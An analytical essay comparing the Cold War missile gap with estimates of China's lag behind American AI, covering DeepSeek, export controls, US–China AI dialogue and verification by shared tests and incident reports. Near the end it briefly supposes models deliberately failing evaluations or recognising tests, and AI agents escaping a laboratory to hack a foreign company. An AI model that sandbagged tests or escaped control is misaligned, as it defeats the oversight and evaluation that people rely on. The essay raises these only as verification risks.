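Neither the United States nor China can see the other's unreleased AI models, so each judges the other mainly by what it publishes. Officials and companies can gain from exaggerating a rival's progress or their own lead. They also cite forecasts to argue for export controls or subsidies, or against slowing down. Fear of a rival's sudden gains can also speed up the development that forecasters are trying to predict.

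American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the late 1950s, when they had to estimate how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. Their forecasts are a useful test case because they can be checked against later satellite photographs of the launch sites.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and that October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A year later, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 soon after. The United States planned to have far fewer, and politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap".

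| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected in 1961 |
| --- | --- |
| August 1958 | 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The last estimate drew on photographs from Corona, a spy satellite that first returned film from orbit in August 1960. Even that estimate was too high. The Soviets had about four launchers in service, while the United States already had several dozen missiles, so the gap was in America's favour.

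Many readers took the 1958 estimate of what Soviet industry could build as a forecast of what it would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But the Soviets found their first missile too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and waited for a better one.

The estimates of August 1960 also matched the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which would operate America's own intercontinental missiles, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, because an analyst who fears one kind of mistake more than another will shade an estimate without lying. If underestimating a rival costs U and overestimating it by the same amount costs O, the safest figure to report is the one at this point in the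 analyst's range:

percentile to report = U / (U + O)

Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is anywhere from 0 to 12 months behind, with every value equally likely. The middle estimate is 6 months. If missing a threat would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the analyst should report the 90th percentile of the rival's progress, which is a lag of only 1.2 months. A policymaker who mistakes this for the middle estimate and adds a safety margin has allowed for the same risk twice.

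The supposed missile gap was also politically useful, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt it, but he didn't want to reveal what the planes could see. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles.

The parallel with AI holds for the motives and for the habit of reasoning from industrial capacity, but it is weaker on how the dispute could end. Satellite images can help analysts find a data centre and estimate its power use, but they don't show how good its models are. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, not knowing whether a rival's algorithms are a year ahead or behind matters as much as a threefold uncertainty about its chips. However, anyone can download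 and test many of China's best models, while American analysts in 1958 had no Soviet missiles to test.

The missile gap was an overestimate, but agencies do not always exaggerate. The US government had earlier expected the first Soviet atomic bomb at least five years later than it came. Langan Riekhof and Lin add the 2002 American estimate that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, of which the invading forces found no evidence. These two large overestimates and one large underestimate all became famous because they were wrong.

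### The DeepSeek shock

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors had assumed that competitive AI needed enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, but DeepSeek appeared to have built a competitive model for less than $6 million.

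That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model from which it developed R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million for V3's final training. The company noted in the paper that this excludes earlier research and experiments. If final training took only about 10% of DeepSeek's computing, as it reportedly did at OpenAI in 2024, all of its computing would have cost about $56 million. Nobody outside the company knows the real share, but it was still a mistake to compare the cost of one training run with a rival's whole budget.

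The apparent lag of one month behind OpenAI's o1 was misleading too. DeepSeek had nearly matched o1, but about four months after OpenAI released a preview of it in September 2024. Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly what one would expect given the falling price of AI. He runs a competitor, but later measurements support his main point. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had been American, and that the best Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

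Langan Riekhof and Lin write that DeepSeek's R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress through academic papers, patents and commercial activity. In their account, officials were surprised because they didn't talk to these researchers often enough and had assumed that a company couldn't compete without the best chips. American export controls had denied DeepSeek those chips, so its engineers tailored their software closely to the chips they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades but largely dropped it when computing power became cheap.

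Few researchers had published a probability that a Chinese company would match o1 by early 2025, so there is no way to check later claims that experts expected it. Export controls may have encouraged the efficiency that then surprised the people who imposed them. That doesn't mean the controls failed, since DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

### Estimates of the gap

By late 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier. Anyone can download these models, and many of them are Chinese. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found DeepSeek behind on almost all of them, and furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks,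 where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. CAISI compared one Chinese company with the best American ones, so its figure can't show how far behind the best Chinese model is. A company that trains its models with popular benchmarks in mind will also look closer to the best American companies on Epoch's index than on long practical tasks its models have never seen.

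Some of the difference between estimates of the gap is noise. On an index that rises by 14 points a year, a four-month gap is less than 5 points. If each country's best score has a typical error of 2 points, the gap between them has a typical error of 2.8 points, or about two and a half months. An estimate of four months and another of six may therefore describe the same gap.

The largest uncertainty concerns models that nobody outside a company has seen. Public scores give the gap between release dates, so a fair estimate has to correct for how long each side waits before releasing a model:

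American lead = public gap + American delay − Chinese delay

| Public gap | American delay | Chinese delay | Actual lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | China leads by 1 month |

If caution leads American companies to hold back their strongest models for longer than the six weeks Anthropic waited to announce Claude Mythos Preview, the gap in public scores between American and Chinese models will shrink even if the actual gap has not. Officials who saw only the public scores would conclude that China was catching up, and might press American companies to hurry.

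How much to trust an interested party also depends on whether the models it describes have been released. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, and the commerce secretary presented its findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests. Claims about a rival's unreleased models can't be checked this way, so the speaker's interests matter much more.

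### One gap, several arguments

People used DeepSeek's success to argue for quite different policies. Amodei concluded in January 2025 that it made export controls more important, because chips would decide who could build the next generation of models. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The same submission asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and relief from state AI laws. In November, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia and wanted to sell more chips to China, told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind".

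Each of them may have been sincere, but the statements are weak evidence because each company would probably have asked for the same policy if the gap had been twice as large. Anthropic could have argued that controls were working and should stay, and Nvidia could have argued that a secure lead made sales safe.

American officials describe China as both behind in chips and a threat in AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China's chip makers are "probably many years behind". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The two claims are compatible, because a country can make good models with inferior chips, as DeepSeek did. But together they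 support tighter controls whether the evidence shows that China is far behind or catching up.

Bessent also noted that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence. The reason is unclear. Their government may want them to buy domestic chips, those chips may be good enough, or the companies may be able to rent better ones abroad. The Commerce Department had restricted such rentals from overseas data centres that same week, which suggests it took the last explanation seriously. An analyst who counted only chips sold to China would have missed the computing power rented abroad.

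Some Chinese AI leaders have been more modest about China's progress than the Americans who warn about it. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, said the gap might be widening. His statement is more credible than a boast because Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong only days before, so admitting weakness wasn't obviously in his interest. But both companies had reason to complain about a shortage of chips, since doing so might win them more help from the state.

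Surveys of Chinese experts are rare, and the best-known comparison comes from the first AI Impacts survey, published in 2017. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in China gave a median of 28 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, while those who had studied in the United States gave 76. Early forecasts of advanced AI therefore don't come only from Silicon Valley. But the survey grouped people by where they had studied, and some of those who studied in China may well have been working in America. It also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers expect now.

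### How the two governments received the warnings

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Donald Trump refused because of China. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Business Today reports that he described the fears as a "sick conspiracy" in a call with Huang, and it quotes Vice President J.D. Vance as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance first said that in Paris in February 2025, so the policy predated the warnings and had little to do with the evidence of 2026. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science council, gave a reason that doesn't depend on China. He argued that companies that think their unreleased models are dangerous should slow down themselves and not wait for the government.

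The estimates of the gap allow a rough check of Trump's argument. Amodei wanted to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If the United States leads by four to seven months and halts alone for a year while China continues at full speed, it would end up five to eight months behind. Trump's worry is reasonable for a halt that long and one-sided. It is much weaker for a two-week pause like OpenAI's, which would shorten the American lead by about half a month. It doesn't apply to a slowdown that both countries accept, and Amodei's plan included international cooperation. The calculation also assumes that China can advance as fast on its own as it does behind a leader, which is doubtful because followers can copy ideas and learn from the leader's released models.

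Beijing also rejected the proposal, but for the opposite reason. Chinese officials called it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports, and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. Amodei's essay had given them grounds for suspicion by warning that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. To a Chinese official, a plan to pace AI that also keeps China behind looks like a plan to preserve the current ranking. Neither government addressed the technical claim that AI was speeding up its own development, so their responses are not evidence about whether that claim is true.

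While both governments were dismissing the warnings, they were also starting to talk to each other about AI. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, chaired the dialogue. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

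The two governments even announced the dialogue under different names, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is probably harmless, but a channel for "SI incidents" will need a shared definition of an incident before anyone can use it quickly. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when Guo was asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he replied that the United Nations should be the main channel.

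The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's (2026) Axios article, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as the 27th. That article appeared before the meeting, so it shows that both sides had confirmed a date but not that the exchange took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In its summary, China promised closer cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. At the same gathering, Trump called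 AI "almost completely good" and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Holding the dialogue as part of the trade talks may limit it, because the officials who discuss AI accidents also negotiate over chips and tariffs. In the week of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. Either side could suspend the AI safety talks to protest a trade decision.

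### Fear of a leap as a cause of one

The Soviet bomb of 1949 helped push the United States to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and Sputnik led it to create the research agency now called DARPA. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that in both cases the Americans were reacting to a rival's success rather than to a new scientific possibility. As the Minuteman programme suggests, forecasts of a rival's success can have the same effect, which is one way a forecast can alter its own outcome.

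Overestimates make such a race faster even if neither side wants one. Suppose two countries each try to spend 10% more on AI than they believe the other spends, and each overestimates the other by 20%. Each round of responses then multiplies spending by

1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32

After three rounds, spending has grown from 100 to 230. With accurate estimates, it would have grown to only 133. Better intelligence would therefore prevent most of the increase, even if both sides still wanted to stay ahead.

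Military planners have a particular reason to fear a hidden leap, because weapons last much longer than AI models. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. A century's worth of progress would then arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve new American nuclear missile submarines made its first deployment. Those submarines deter an attack only while an enemy can't find them. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, not a forecast, but the example explains why a general who gives such a leap a 5% chance may still want to pay for a head start.

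Rivalry can also speed up the weaker side. Export controls encouraged efficient software and gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. If those efforts succeed, the controls will have helped to prove wrong the forecasters who assumed they would keep China years behind. If the efforts fail, Bessent's "many years" will look about right. Forecasts of Chinese progress should therefore account for the controls' potential to speed it up as well as slow it down.

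### Better intelligence about a rival

Officials can reduce some of these errors without any agreement. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend having scientists and engineers work under a rival's constraints to anticipate its next move. Before January 2025, for example, a government could have given an American team the chips DeepSeek was thought to have and asked for the best model they could train. Success would have shown that a model like R1 was possible, but the government would have learned much less from a failure, since DeepSeek might have had better ideas or more chips. The exercise also goes wrong when the team accepts the chip limit but otherwise works as Americans would, a mistake known as mirror imaging.

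Using AI to collect more data won't solve the problem by itself. Brenner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that the data needed to prevent a surprise are often unavailable, and that AI won't stop people from misreading or politicising information. The missile gap supports his argument. The Air Force and the Navy disagreed over the same evidence, and new photographs, rather than better analysis, resolved their disagreement.

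Officials also struggle to judge AI at home. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. The researchers conclude that governments need better information from the AI laboratories, much as Cold War planners needed it from nuclear scientists. OpenAI has an interest in being the source of that information. Unlike the nuclear scientists, most of whom worked for the government, an AI company that advises officials on the danger from China is also advising them on its own regulation.

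### What shared testing and incident reports could verify

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his plan for a direct channel that the two countries could use to alert each other to serious incidents.

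The two countries could settle disputes about measurement by exchanging methods. If both ran the same tests on a model that anyone can download, with the same harness and the same computing power per attempt, they should get the same score. If they didn't, they could look for the error together. This would make estimates of the gap more reliable, at least for released models. They could also check whether a given safeguard works on a specific version of a model.

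A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better harness might bring the ability out. A test also can't rule out that the developer withheld its strongest model or trained the submitted one to fail on purpose. Results are even harder to trust when models can recognise tests. Testers with employee-level access to a laboratory could detect some of these tricks, but neither government has offered the other such access. Sharing the tests is also risky, because a good test of hacking ability could reveal which attacks a country fears, and the rival's companies could train models on it.

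Incident reports have a different use, because they could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. Bessent may have had this in mind when he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese company, the victims might reasonably suspect the American government. The recipient of a quick message with technical records could compare the records with the traces on its own computers. It still couldn't be sure the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack might send the same message.

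Silence on the channel is harder to interpret than a report. If a country has n serious incidents a year on average, and reports each with probability r, then

chance of a year without a report = e^(−n × r)

Suppose a reckless AI programme has two serious incidents a year and a careful one has 0.2.

| Share of incidents reported | Silence from a reckless programme | Silence from a careful programme | Shift in odds towards careful |
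| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 17% | 84% | 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 |

A year without reported accidents is reassuring only if the country usually reports them, and outsiders have to judge that from incidents they discover in other ways. Incidents that cross a border help them judge, because the victim knows about them whether or not the country they came from admits them. A capability that grows quietly inside a laboratory produces no incident to report, so this reporting channel would give no warning of the kind of shock that Kokotajlo and Christiano fear most.

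The promise to keep people in charge of military AI may be the hardest to verify. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Satellite images can't show whether an officer thought about a decision or approved a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations while technically remaining involved.

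Each government would also need good testers of its own to check the other's claims. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the US government has no dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. A majority also put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The lack of testers is easier to confirm than the risk of catastrophe. Without such testers, American officials would depend on American companies even to judge a Chinese model that anyone can download.
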